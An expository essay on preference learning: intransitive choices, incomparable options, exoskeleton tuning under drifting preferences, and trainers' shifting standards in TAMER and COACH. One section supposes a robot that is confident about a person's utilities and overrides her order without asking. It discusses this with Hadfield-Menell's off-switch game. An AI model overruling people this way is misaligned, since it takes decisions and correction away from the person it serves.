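Whatever f is, g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) then equals zero. The three strengths can't all be positive, so the model rules out a cycle before it has seen any data. Chau and colleagues require only that

g(x, x′) = −g(x′, x)

which makes the two options' chances of winning add up to 100%. They call the result a generalised preferential Gaussian process.

In both models, a kernel sets how much the answer about one pair of options, (u, u′), affects the prediction for another pair, (v, v′). Both build this kernel from an ordinary kernel k, which compares single options:

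Standard: k(u, v) + k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v)

Generalised: k(u, v) k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′) k(u′, v)

Suppose the soups have nothing in common, so that k is 1 between a soup and itself and 0 between any two different soups. In the standard model, the strength of the preference for A over B then has a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of the preference for A over D. If A beats B, A is probably a good soup, so it will probably beat D too. In the generalised model the correlation is 0, because A's win over B might be due to something about that particular pair. If D tastes much like B, so that k between them is 0.8, the correlation is 0.9 in the standard model and 0.8 in the generalised model. The generalised model can therefore learn about a new pair only from pairs that resemble it on both sides, while the standard model learns from any comparison that includes either option.

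Chau and colleagues proved that if k is rich enough, the generalised kernel can approximate any continuous, bounded g that has the required symmetry and fades to zero for extreme options. They acknowledge that the kernel was not new. Pahikkala and colleagues had used it in 2010 to model relations that go in circles, such as results in sport.

### Fights, football and citations

Chau and colleagues tested both models on four real datasets. They trained each model on 70% of the results, predicted the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

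| Data | Competitors | Results | Generalised model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fights between male Cape dwarf chameleons | 35 | 104 | 78% | 51% |
| Fights between male flat lizards | 77 | 100 | 83% | 80% |
| American football, 2000 to 2018 | 32 | 213 a season | 59% | 51% |
| Citations between computer science papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 74% | 66% |

The generalised model predicted better every time, although the gap for the flat lizards was not statistically significant. Chau and colleagues say the results support their conjecture that violations of rankability are "ubiquitous in real-world preferential data". This conclusion is broad for these data, since none of them record a person comparing two options and saying which is better.

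Better prediction doesn't prove that the results are unrankable, either. Chau and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, giving it each contest in both orders. Because the training data are symmetric, the best weights for one competitor's features are the negatives of the weights for the other's, so the prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, which amounts to a single ranking. This model reached 71% on the chameleons, so a model that can't represent cycles closes most of the 27-point gap between the two Gaussian processes. On football it reached 65%, the best result of any model. It did worse than both Gaussian processes on the lizards and the citations.

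Football was also the dataset that Chau and colleagues classed as least rankable. They used the clustering coefficient as a rough guide to rankability. It measures how often two opponents of the same team have also played each other. But a tournament where every team plays every other has the highest possible coefficient, even if the stronger team wins every match. A high coefficient shows that cycles are possible, but one has to check the match results to see whether any occur.

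A missing feature, like a cycle, can prevent a single ranking from fitting the data. The chameleon data come from *Multiple signals in chameleon contests* (Stuart-Fox, Firth and colleagues, 2006), which analysed the fights with a single-ranking model and found that males with a taller head crest and a larger coloured patch on the flank tended to win. *Package {BradleyTerry2}* (Turner and Firth, 2025) used a similar model and found that most of the variation came from how many of his previous two fights each male had won. This number changes from fight to fight, so physical measurements don't capture it. Chau and colleagues describe their inputs as physical measurements, so their models had to account for the effect of experience in some other way.

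The citation data are an even clearer case. A paper can normally cite only papers that already exist, so nearly all citations follow the order of publication, and there can be few real cycles. The models received an average of the word embeddings (numerical codes for meaning) from each title and abstract, but not the publication date. The generalised model was better at predicting from these averages which of two papers had cited the other. This improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence about whether the underlying order exists.

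Adding the missing feature often takes few extra parameters. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to Turner and Firth's software, fits one strength per team to the 1987 baseball results of seven teams. Adding a single number for home advantage significantly improves the fit, and the model estimates that playing at home raises a team's odds of winning by 35%. Without that number, three evenly matched teams that each beat the next one at home would look like a cycle.

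The soup comparisons may also leave out an input, just as the questions about Alice's thermostat left out whether she was exercising. Perhaps the person compared A with B and B with C at lunch, but always compared C with A in the evening, when a heavy soup like C is more welcome. To find out, one can ask for the comparison of C with A at lunch. If A now wins, the missing input was the time of day. If C still wins 8 times in 10, the time of day doesn't explain the cycle, and one can test another explanation, such as the order of tasting. One can't run such tests on the flat-lizard data because, as Turner and Firth note, no pair of lizards fought more than once. With one fight per pair, one can't tell an upset from a stable advantage.

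The search for missing inputs needs a limit. Chau and colleagues describe a case in which the description of C contains a cue that matters when the alternative is A but not when it is B. One could treat the alternative as part of the context and give C one value when it is compared with A and another when it is compared with B. But such a function can fit any set of choices, so the claim that a reward exists has content only if an option's value stays the same whatever it is compared with.

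### What "best" can mean in a circle

In a cycle, no option has the highest f, so Bayesian optimisation has no maximum to find and regret (the shortfall from the best option) is undefined. A program that kept the winner of the latest comparison would move from A to C to B and back to A.

The most natural replacement is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. If there is a single reward function and one option has the highest reward, that option is the Condorcet winner. None of the three soups is a Condorcet winner. Chau and colleagues cite work by Zoghi and colleagues on comparing search-engine ranking methods, in which cases without a Condorcet winner far outnumbered cases with one.

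Another candidate is the option with the highest average win rate. All three soups tie at 50% in the 8-in-10 cycle, but a lopsided cycle can have a winner. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, the averages are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. A comes first even though C usually beats it. But the winner can depend on which other soups are included. If a fourth soup, D, always loses to C and wins half the time against A and B, C's average rises to 67% and A's falls to 60%. C then comes first, although the win rates among A, B and C haven't changed.

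When a program fits a single reward to such choices and the data contain every pair equally often, the standard logistic model ranks options by total wins, which gives the same order as average win rate. The "best" option therefore depends partly on which options the engineer included and which pairs the program presented.

The cook can also avoid naming a single winner. One way is to draw one of the three original soups at random. No fixed soup beats this draw more than half the time. A, for example, wins 80% of the time against B, 20% against C and 50% against itself, which averages 50%. Another way is to report something weaker than a ranking that the person's choices do support, namely that A, B and C all belong on the menu and that D, if it loses to all three, does not.

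### Options that a person cannot compare

A single ranking can fail to fit a person's choices even when they contain no cycle. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) gives the example of a customer choosing a laptop who cares about speed, storage and weight. She may be unable to say which laptop is best, because one is faster and another lighter. She may also not know yet whether she will use it for heavy computing or for office work.

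Benavoli and colleagues use a choice function, which takes the options on offer and returns the set a person would keep. If a laptop buyer rejects a laptop, she strictly prefers at least one of the others to it, but she needn't say which. If she keeps two, she can't compare them, whereas the traditional reading is that she finds them equally good. A small discount on one would settle the choice if they were equally good, but a buyer torn between speed and weight may still be torn after saving ten euros.

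To explain these sets, the model gives each option several utilities instead of one. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is better on every utility. Alice keeps every option that no other option dominates. Suppose the utilities for speed and lightness are as follows.

| Laptop | Speed | Lightness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 9 | 3 |
| Light | 3 | 9 |
| Old | 8 | 2 |

Alice keeps Fast and Light when offered all three, and rejects Old, which Fast beats on both counts. When offered only Light and Old, she keeps both. No single set of numbers can represent these choices. If one did, then by the theorem on utility functions, her preference for Fast over Old would mean that she also prefers Fast to Light or Light to Old, but she has neither preference.

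To allow for mistakes, the model applies the bell curve to each utility separately. For two options x and y with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, the probability that Alice keeps only x is the product of the terms

Φ( (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / σ )

over all the utilities. The probability that she keeps only y is the same product with x and y exchanged, and the remainder is the probability that she keeps both. With σ at 1, she keeps only Fast in 71% of comparisons with Old, only Old in 3%, and both in 27%. Between Fast and Light she almost always keeps both. Each utility has its own Gaussian process, and the program chooses the number of utilities by checking how well each version predicts answers left out of the training data.

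Benavoli and colleagues tested this on five engineering datasets with three measured outputs each. In one, the options were settings of a 3D printer, and the outputs were the roughness, strength and stretch of the printed part. A simulated chooser used the three outputs as utilities. The standard and generalised models can't accept "both" as an answer, so the researchers settled each conflict by a coin toss or by a majority rule that picked the option ahead on two of the three outputs. The table gives the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

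| Data | Choice sets | Standard, majority | Standard, coin toss | Generalised, majority | Generalised, coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AM (3D printing) | 90 | 84 | 74 | 86 | 73 |
| EDM | 88 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 82 |
| Jura | 91 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Slump | 91 | 93 | 83 | 90 | 79 |
| Vehicle | 93 | 89 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

The model with choice sets did best in every case except Slump under the majority rule. The program found the correct number of utilities, three, in all five datasets. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models received different answers and no model can predict a coin toss. It is also weak evidence about people, since the simulated chooser followed the theory exactly. Still, forced answers can destroy a lot of information. In the 3D-printing data, the standard model lost 16 points when a coin toss replaced "both".

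The majority rule can itself create a perfect cycle. If laptop A ranks first, second and third on three criteria, B ranks third, first and second, and C ranks second, third and first, then B beats A on two criteria out of three, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two. Someone who chooses this way has a clear order on every criterion and still goes round in circles, without making a single mistake. (A group of people who vote on pairs can do the same.)

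### Why a forced choice looks like an error

Most systems that learn from comparisons don't accept "I can't compare these" as an answer. Even when people are allowed to decline to choose, analysts often discard that information. Turner and Firth include data from 303 students who compared six European management schools in pairs and were allowed to state no preference. The simplest treatment in their software counts such an answer as half a win for each school, as though the student had found them equal.

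In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model what a person does when forced to choose. The person gives weight w to the first utility and 1 − w to the second, then picks the option with the higher total. But people can't hold the weight perfectly steady, so w varies at random from one question to the next. Suppose Alice's weight on speed averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Between Fast and Light, she picks Fast whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 69% of the time, and Light otherwise.

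From outside, this looks like the ordinary comparison model. If t is the average weight, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between x and y on the two utilities, the probability of choosing x is approximately

Φ( (t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) )

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight. The numerator is a difference in a single reward, the weighted average of the two utilities. The denominator takes the place of the noise. It is large when the utilities pull in opposite directions and small when they agree. A machine that learns from the choices sees a person with one reward function who picks the worse option 31% of the time, although each of Alice's choices was right by the weights she had in mind.

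Reversals that cluster where two criteria conflict are a sign of incomparable options, while reversals that depend only on how close the options are suggest that the person can't tell them apart. For Fast against Light, the gap in average reward is 0.6 and Alice reverses her choice 31% of the time. A model with the same noise everywhere, fitted to that pair, would predict 20% reversals for Fast against Old, where the gap is 1.0. But Alice never reverses that choice, because Fast wins at every weight. Varying weights can produce a majority cycle only when there are three or more utilities, because with two the more frequent choice always matches the choice at the median weight.

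### Should a machine keep preferences incomplete?

Benavoli and colleagues then argue that a machine that mistakes such conflict for error may wrongly overrule the person. They build on a game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot has found an alternative to the current plan. The robot can carry out the alternative at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who allows the change or switches the robot off. The robot aims to maximize the person's utility.

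If the person never makes mistakes, the robot loses nothing by deferring. If the person sometimes picks the worse option and the robot is certain of the person's utilities, deferring is never optimal, because the robot could choose correctly every time. If the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's error rate.

Suppose Alice has ordered Light and the robot could change the order to Fast. With a single reward and an average weight of 0.55, Fast is worth 6.3 and Light 5.7. If the robot asks Alice, she will choose Light 31% of the time, so asking has an expected value of about 6.1, which is less than the value of Fast. A robot that is certain of these numbers therefore changes the order without asking. If the robot keeps the two utilities separate, it compares (9, 3) for Fast with (3, 9) for Light. Neither option is better on both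 utilities, so the robot has no grounds for overruling her. In general, Benavoli and colleagues prove that once the machine allows for incomparable options, deferring to a person who makes no errors is never worse on every utility than acting alone. They conclude that people who give feedback should be able to say that two options are incomparable, and that a procedure that forces a choice is "flawed from the start".

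Benavoli and colleagues' argument identifies a bad reason for overruling people, but it removes only that one. By their own theorem, acting alone is better again if the person also makes real mistakes and the robot is certain of all the utilities. A robot with a single reward already has some reason to ask when it is uncertain, so the case for incomplete preferences is strongest against an overconfident machine. Benavoli and colleagues also expect a robot that must learn several utilities to be less certain and to defer more often, and it takes no action between incomparable options. With many criteria, nearly all options are incomparable. If the criteria are independent, one of two random options dominates the other half the time with two criteria but only 6% of the time with five, so a robot that asks about every incomparable pair would be little help as an assistant.

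### The case for one ranking anyway

Even if people's choices sometimes go in circles, a defender of the standard model can still prefer a single ranking because it is often close enough and needs less data. For example, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* counts 3,727 citations between four statistics journals and treats each as a win for the cited journal. Fitting one score per journal reduces the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 1,925 to 4.3. With three degrees of freedom left, a correct model would have a deviance at least that large about a quarter of the time. The model predicts that *Biometrika* receives 62% of the citations between it and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and the actual figure is 61%. Each pair of journals had hundreds of citations, so a sizeable cycle would have shown up.

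For n options, a single ranking needs n − 1 numbers, while a model with a free strength for every pair needs n(n − 1)/2. For the 35 chameleons, that means learning 34 or 595 numbers from 104 fights. The kernels make this easier by sharing information between similar animals, but the generalised kernel shares less. In simulations by Chau and colleagues with 30 competitors, the standard model predicted better than the generalised one when there was a single ranking and few results. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also found that the standard model did better when the simulated chooser had one utility. Even in their five engineering datasets, where the three utilities conflicted, it did better in six of the ten comparisons and worse in two. They add that if a person resolves conflicts with fixed weights, the choices are consistent again and a single reward is enough.

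A single ranking fits worse as the cycle gets stronger. When each soup beats the next 8 times in 10, a single ranking predicts half the choices correctly, although 80% is possible, and about ten comparisons are typically enough for the better fit of a model that allows a cycle to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If each soup beat the next only 55% of the time, a single ranking would lose five percentage points of accuracy, and reaching the same threshold would take roughly 380 comparisons.

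## Exoskeleton wearers whose preferences may change as they adapt

Even if one ranking fits everything a person chooses today, it may not fit what they choose next month. Powered exoskeletons are a good place to look for such changes because people adapt as they use them. An exoskeleton is a robot worn on the body, with motors that help move the wearer's limbs. Engineers have to set how hard the motors push and when, and the best settings differ from person to person. They can find these settings by measuring how much energy the wearer burns, which is slow and ignores comfort and balance, or by asking the wearer which settings they prefer.

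### Tuning a hip exoskeleton in twenty comparisons

The hip exoskeleton in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* applies a torque (a turning force) that rises and falls over the gait cycle, the time from one step to the next with the same leg. Three points, each with a time and a height, set the shape of the torque curve, so the program has six numbers to tune.

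The wearer walks on a treadmill with one curve, then with another, and says which is better. The program fits a Gaussian process to the answers using Chu and Ghahramani's comparison formula, then proposes the next pair. Following Srinivas and colleagues' rule, it chooses each setting for the highest predicted value plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The multiple is larger for one of the two, which makes that setting more exploratory and keeps the other closer to the current favourite. Both multiples shrink as answers accumulate. To save time, the program draws 90% of candidates from a normal distribution centred near the settings that have done best so far, and the rest at random.

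If the wearer can't decide, the program records one vote for each setting, which lowers the uncertainty just as a real change of mind would.

Five healthy people who already knew the exoskeleton tuned it at three walking speeds, with two runs of 20 comparisons at each speed. After the twentieth comparison, the program began comparing the optimised curve with random ones, without telling the wearer. Wearers chose the optimised curve 90.7% of the time, which is consistent with 136 out of 150 choices, at five choices per run. A run took about 21 minutes, including these checks.

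That is quick for six parameters, but comparison with a random curve is a weak test, and wearers picked the optimised curve less reliably when the random one resembled it. The checks also came within minutes of the training, so they show that the program had learned what the wearer liked during that run. The researchers restarted the search for every run, which could have tested stability at each speed, but the curves they show for 1 metre per second average the runs together. They gave wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking so that fatigue wouldn't affect the choices, and the model has no input for time or fatigue.

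### Do wearers return to the same setting?

A more direct test is to hide the settings and have people find their favourite again. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, did this with 24 people wearing ankle exoskeletons. The wearers used a touchscreen that showed only a blank grid, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). Moving along one axis changed the peak torque, and moving along the other changed its timing. The researchers wiped the screen and shuffled the layout between trials, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), so people had to go by feel instead of remembering where to press.

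Exoskeleton wearers took 105 seconds on average to settle on a setting, and their choices were fairly consistent. Each wearer's choices varied with an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres (N·m) in torque and 1.5% of the gait cycle in timing, while preferences across the whole group ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 N·m and from 54.1% to 59.2% of the cycle. If a wearer's choices follow a bell curve, two of them would typically differ by about 1.9 N·m. This consistency is good evidence, which the grasping trials couldn't provide, that preferences are stable over a short period.

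The standard deviation of a person's preferred torque may hide a trend. The 12 people who were new to exoskeletons came to prefer more torque during the experiment. If someone's preferred torque climbs steadily by 5 N·m over ten trials, the standard deviation is about 1.7 N·m even with no random error. One has to look at the order of the choices to tell a trend from random error. Ingraham and colleagues write that preference is "a dynamic quantity" that people can nevertheless identify reliably.

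Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, also rechecked wearers' choices. Eight people made 12 comparisons, rested, and then compared their preferred torque curve with an altered version. They stayed with their original choice. However, the alterations were large. The peak torque changed by 2 N·m in a permitted range 3 N·m wide, and the timings changed by 7% of the gait cycle in ranges 10% wide. A wearer's preference could have shifted a fair amount without reversing the choice.

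A wearer who later chooses a different setting may also have little preference between the two. In Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 novices tuned four timings of a hip exoskeleton by remote control. Walking with their chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the device's assistance off. Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of the stride did not significantly change that saving. If comfort is equally insensitive to timing, people may choose quite different timings on different days while their reward function stays the same.

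### Three reasons for a different answer

Suppose a wearer prefers 10 N·m of torque in her first session and 14 N·m in her third. She may be more tired and want more help, her body may have learned to use the exoskeleton's push, or she may have begun to care more about speed and less about comfort. Only the last is preference drift, a change in the standard by which a person judges. In the other two cases, her standard may be unchanged, but the same setting now feels different. A program given only the settings needs a new reward function in all three cases.

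The clearest attempt to study fatigue is Baek, Park and Kim (2026), *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*. Six people lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton, and before some rounds they did 15 or 30 curls without its help. After 30 curls, their preferred settings shifted towards a stronger and earlier push with both light and heavy weights, as one would expect if their arms were tired. But the rounds without exercise always came first and the rounds after 30 curls always came last, so the shift could also be due to practice with the device. Adding a final round without exercise beforehand, after a long rest, would help to separate the two, because rest should remove the effect of fatigue but not that of practice.

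Wearers' bodies do adapt, but most of the evidence comes from measurements of walking rather than from choices. VillancioWolter (2026), in *Exploring effects of exoskeleton control parameters on human gait features*, followed ten novices over five training days. Accounting for the individual and the training day improved every model of how the settings affected gait. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training kept reducing people's energy use until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. A novice in a 21-minute tuning run is therefore still early in this process. Ingraham's novices came to prefer higher torque, which could reflect bodily adaptation or growing trust in the machine.

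The evidence that wearers change their view of what matters is mostly suggestive. In Ingraham's study, the 12 knowledgeable participants preferred more torque than the novices. The University of Michigan describes this group as already experienced with exoskeletons, but Exoskeleton Report says it included people who had heard of the devices but never worn one. If so, physical adaptation can't fully explain the difference, and expectations probably matter too.

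In *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), three people each tried 40 gaits in an exoskeleton that moves both legs. They labelled each gait from "very bad" to "good" and could also compare it with the one before. The two experienced wearers' answers depended most on step duration and pelvis roll, while the newcomer's depended most on pelvis pitch. With only one newcomer, this difference may come from the individuals rather than their experience. Li and colleagues also warn that the labels were very noisy, and that past experience and the order of the gaits may have affected them.

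The evidence that wearers' preferences change lastingly is weak. It consists mainly of one upward trend among novices during an experiment and some comparisons between different people. A better study would have the same wearers choose settings blind on the first day, after a week and after a month, both when fresh and when tired, and rate comfort and effort separately each time. Until someone runs such a study, a developer has some reason to retune a novice's device after a few hours of use, but much less reason to expect an experienced wearer's preferences to keep changing.

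### Letting old answers fade

If preferences do move, the simplest repair is the discounting kernel from *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, which is the usual kernel times a factor that shrinks with time:

k(x, x′) × (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2)

Here t and t′ are the numbers of the two trials, and ε is the drift rate, between 0 and 1. The reward is fixed when ε is 0 and unrelated from one trial to the next when ε is 1. With ε at 0.1, a setting's values have a correlation of 0.95 on neighbouring trials and 0.35 on trials 20 apart. At 20 trials apart, even knowing the old value exactly would remove only 12% of the variance in the new one.

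The order and spacing of the ratings now matter. Suppose a wearer rates a setting 80 and later rates it 40, with the same prior and noise as in the robot grasp example. With a fixed reward, the model predicted 58.9. With ε at 0.1, it predicts 55.5 if the two ratings came on consecutive trials, because such a sudden change is probably noise. If they came 20 trials apart, it predicts 44.0, because the first rating is nearly irrelevant by then.

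A drawback of modeling changing preferences is that the wearer has to keep answering questions. If she rates one setting on every trial, the uncertainty about its current value falls to 6.7 and stays there. A fixed-reward model reaches 6.7 after two ratings and 5 after four. If the program then leaves the setting alone for 20 trials, the uncertainty climbs back to 18.9, almost where it started. In a run of 20 comparisons like those with the hip exoskeleton, the first answers would have little influence on the estimates by the end.

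The regret results show the same limit. For any fixed drift rate, Bogunovic and colleagues proved that no method can push average regret below a level proportional to ε, even if it saw the whole reward function after each trial, because the best setting can move again before the next trial. Their upper bounds are much looser. For the smooth kernel, average regret is at most of order ε^(1/6) with fading answers and ε^(1/8) with restarts from scratch at regular intervals. Mandl and Kekkonen tightened the bound for fading answers to ε^(1/4). The table shows how much slower the drift must be for each bound to halve, ignoring logarithmic factors.

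| Result | Order of average regret | Slowing of drift that halves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound, regular restarts (2016) | ε^(1/8) | 256 times |
| Upper bound, fading answers (2016) | ε^(1/6) | 64 times |
| Upper bound, fading answers (2026) | ε^(1/4) | 16 times |
| Lower bound, any method (2016) | ε | 2 times |

The actual loss from drift lies somewhere between the last two rows. The bounds also describe long runs, and Mandl and Kekkonen simulated 10,000 rounds. A wearer answers only a few dozen questions in a session, so the bounds are more relevant to a device that someone wears for months. A designer could still use the simulations' finding that the best multiple of the uncertainty rose from about 1.5 at a drift rate of 0.1 to about 2.5 at 0.001. Exploring is more useful when preferences move slowly because what the program learns stays true for longer.

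Someone also has to choose ε. In simulations with a true drift rate of 0.01, Bogunovic and colleagues found that regret rose only slowly as ε was set further above that rate. Setting ε slightly too low did little harm, but setting it much too low raised regret rapidly, and regret was highest when ε was zero. These results favour forgetting a little too much when there is drift. In their tests on highway traffic, the fixed-reward method did about as well as methods that forget on days when the fastest stretches of road stayed the same.

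They could estimate ε from data. Their test on office temperatures used nearly 20,000 readings, taken by 46 sensors at ten-minute intervals over three days. Twenty answers from one wearer can't give a precise drift rate, especially when noise can produce the same reversals as drift.

The designer must also decide what t counts. Counting trials would miss an hour of practice between two of them, and counting calendar days would include days when the exoskeleton wasn't worn. If t counts minutes of walking and preferences drift at a rate of ε = 0.01 per minute, Mandl and Kekkonen's conversion for spaced observations, 1 − (1 − ε)^Δ for a gap of Δ minutes, gives a rate of about 0.1 per question when questions come ten minutes apart.

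### Adding the conditions as an input

Fading suits a change whose cause nobody can measure. It is a poor fit for fatigue, because a rested wearer may want what she wanted that morning, just when the program has discounted her morning answers. If the cause is measurable, one can make it an input, like Alice's activity in the thermostat example. For a setting x and a context c, such as slope, walking speed or load, Baek and colleagues use the kernel

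k(x, x′) × k_c(c, c′)

where the second factor shrinks as the conditions become less alike. (Fading is a special case of this, with time as the context.) With the length scale they chose for their simulations, the reward at the slowest of three evenly spaced speeds has a correlation of 0.61 with the reward at the middle speed and 0.14 with the reward at the fastest.

Besides the elbow study, the researchers had six people try 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. At higher speeds, people favoured a stronger and earlier push. For most wearers, preferences were more alike in similar conditions, as the kernel assumes. The researchers then measured how closely each model's estimates from five trials per condition matched a reference fitted to all of that person's answers in that condition.

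| Model | Correlation, ankle | Correlation, elbow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate reward for each condition | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| One reward, conditions ignored | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| One reward, conditions as an input | 0.720 | 0.526 |

To match the last row, the separate models would have needed about 7.9 trials per condition for the ankle and 6.0 for the elbow. So adding context can reduce the number of questions needed, while fading increases it. The six-parameter hip exoskeleton doesn't get this reduction, because its wearers repeat the whole search at every speed.

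The gains are modest and come from reanalysing recorded answers rather than tuning a device as someone wears it. With 20 trials per condition, the context model did slightly worse than separate models on the elbow data. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing answers lowered the average correlation by 0.12. The data can't show how often people change their minds within a condition. If a participant preferred a setting they had just given a lower label, the researchers had them judge again until the conflict disappeared, and kept only the final answers. Some of those conflicts were surely slips, but this procedure would also have removed early signs of changing preferences.

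A designer can combine both repairs by multiplying the two kernels, so that the context covers the known causes of change and fading covers the rest. Fading suits bodily adaptation poorly, because adaptation has a direction and levels off, while the fading kernel treats drift as equally likely either way and never-ending. Minutes of experience would be a better input, since the model could then learn that novices want more torque over time until their preferences settle. But each wearer goes through the first two hours only once, so to predict a novice's later preferences, the program has to use data from earlier wearers and assume that people adapt in similar ways. That assumption is a form of the commonality claim.

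## Trainers who judge a learning agent by shifting standards

An exoskeleton mostly stays the same while its wearer adapts to it, but a robot or game-playing program changes as it learns. People scoring it during that time may judge each attempt against its recent performance. Similarly, a piano teacher might praise a beginner for getting through a piece, then criticise the same pupil a year later for playing it no better, even though the teacher's idea of good playing may not have changed.

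### TAMER and COACH

In 2009 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches a program act and sends it positive or negative signals. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) states TAMER's assumption that the trainer has an internal reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score of −1, 0 or +1. The program estimates this function and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan further ahead, so the trainer has to consider later consequences when scoring an action. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to handle more complex inputs, but still assumed that each score applies to one action in one situation.

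MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, rejected this assumption. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a score as relative to how well the agent currently performs:

score = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's possible actions in that situation, weighted by how often it takes each one.

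Suppose a robot takes one action per attempt, choosing among three actions worth 2, 5 and 7. At first it takes the worst action two-thirds of the time and the middle one otherwise, so it averages 3 per attempt. After some practice it takes the middle and best actions equally often, so it averages 6.

| Worth of the action | Score when the usual level is 3 | Score when the usual level is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
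| 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | +2 | −1 |
| 7 | +4 | +1 |

The middle action earns +2 early on and −1 later. The trainer's goal hasn't changed, but no fixed function of situation and action can produce both scores. If a program that assumes such a function remembers +2 for the middle action and then receives +1 for the best one, it will prefer the middle one. The scores also don't show that the robot has improved, because they average zero in both periods.

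A trainer's shifting standards look like what *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls real drift if a program has data only on situations and actions. In real drift, touching the same object first earns a reward and later a punishment. If the data also included the robot's usual level of performance, the program could explain every score with one unchanging goal.

COACH avoids estimating a reward function. It uses each score to adjust the agent's behaviour directly:

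Δθ = α × score × ∇ log π(s, a)

The vector θ contains the settings that determine the agent's behaviour, π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. A positive score therefore always encourages the action, a negative one discourages it, and a zero changes nothing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the trainer's scores follow the relative formula exactly.

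MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach a version of TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the estimate for staying still below the estimate for driving forward, a problem COACH doesn't have.

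In simulations, TAMER did slightly better than COACH when scores depended only on the action. When scores were relative to the agent's current performance, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs made no progress in 100 attempts. So which algorithm to choose depends on which kind of score people give.

### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was programmed in advance. On the first two walks, one group saw it cross the green squares, another saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. On the third walk, all three groups saw the safe but roundabout route.

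| First two walks | Behaviour on the third walk | Average score for its first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Improved | +9.8 |
| Roundabout | Unchanged | −18.3 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 |

If scores depended only on the situation and action, the three averages should be about equal. But the dog that had improved scored significantly higher than the other two. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this difference because the groups had all watched two walks, though it could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

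The study supports the general idea of relative scoring more than COACH's specific formula. The formula predicts a score of about zero for a dog that repeats its usual behaviour and the lowest score for a dog that gets worse. But the unchanged dog had the lowest average, although it did not differ significantly from the dog that got worse. People may have become impatient with a dog that ignored their scores and kept taking the same detour. Each participant saw only one history, so the study compares groups and does not show one person changing a score.

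A trainer's uncertainty about the best action can't explain the result either. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models a trainer who has one preferred action in each situation and praises other actions less often the further they are from it. With a spread of one step, the trainer praises an action one step away 61% as often as the preferred action. This explains why a trainer sometimes praises a mediocre action, but the rate of praise doesn't depend on what the agent did before.

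### Turning live scores into comparisons

Comparing two scores given at about the same time cancels out a shift in the trainer's standard, as it does a rater's good mood. In the robot example, the scores for the best and middle actions both fall by 3 between the two periods, so the best action still scores 2 points more.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) built a method on this idea. It used recordings from *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 people with no training in the tasks scored agents live by hovering a mouse over a scale. In the three tasks, the agent bowled, searched a maze for treasure while seeing only the parts it had explored, and chased a moving opponent through a maze. Each person's data included 5 minutes of scores for bowling and 10 minutes for each maze task.

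GUIDE trains a neural network to imitate a human trainer's scores and take over when the trainer leaves. Zhang, Ji and colleagues say that people's criteria often change during training, but they still model the score as a fixed function of the situation and action.

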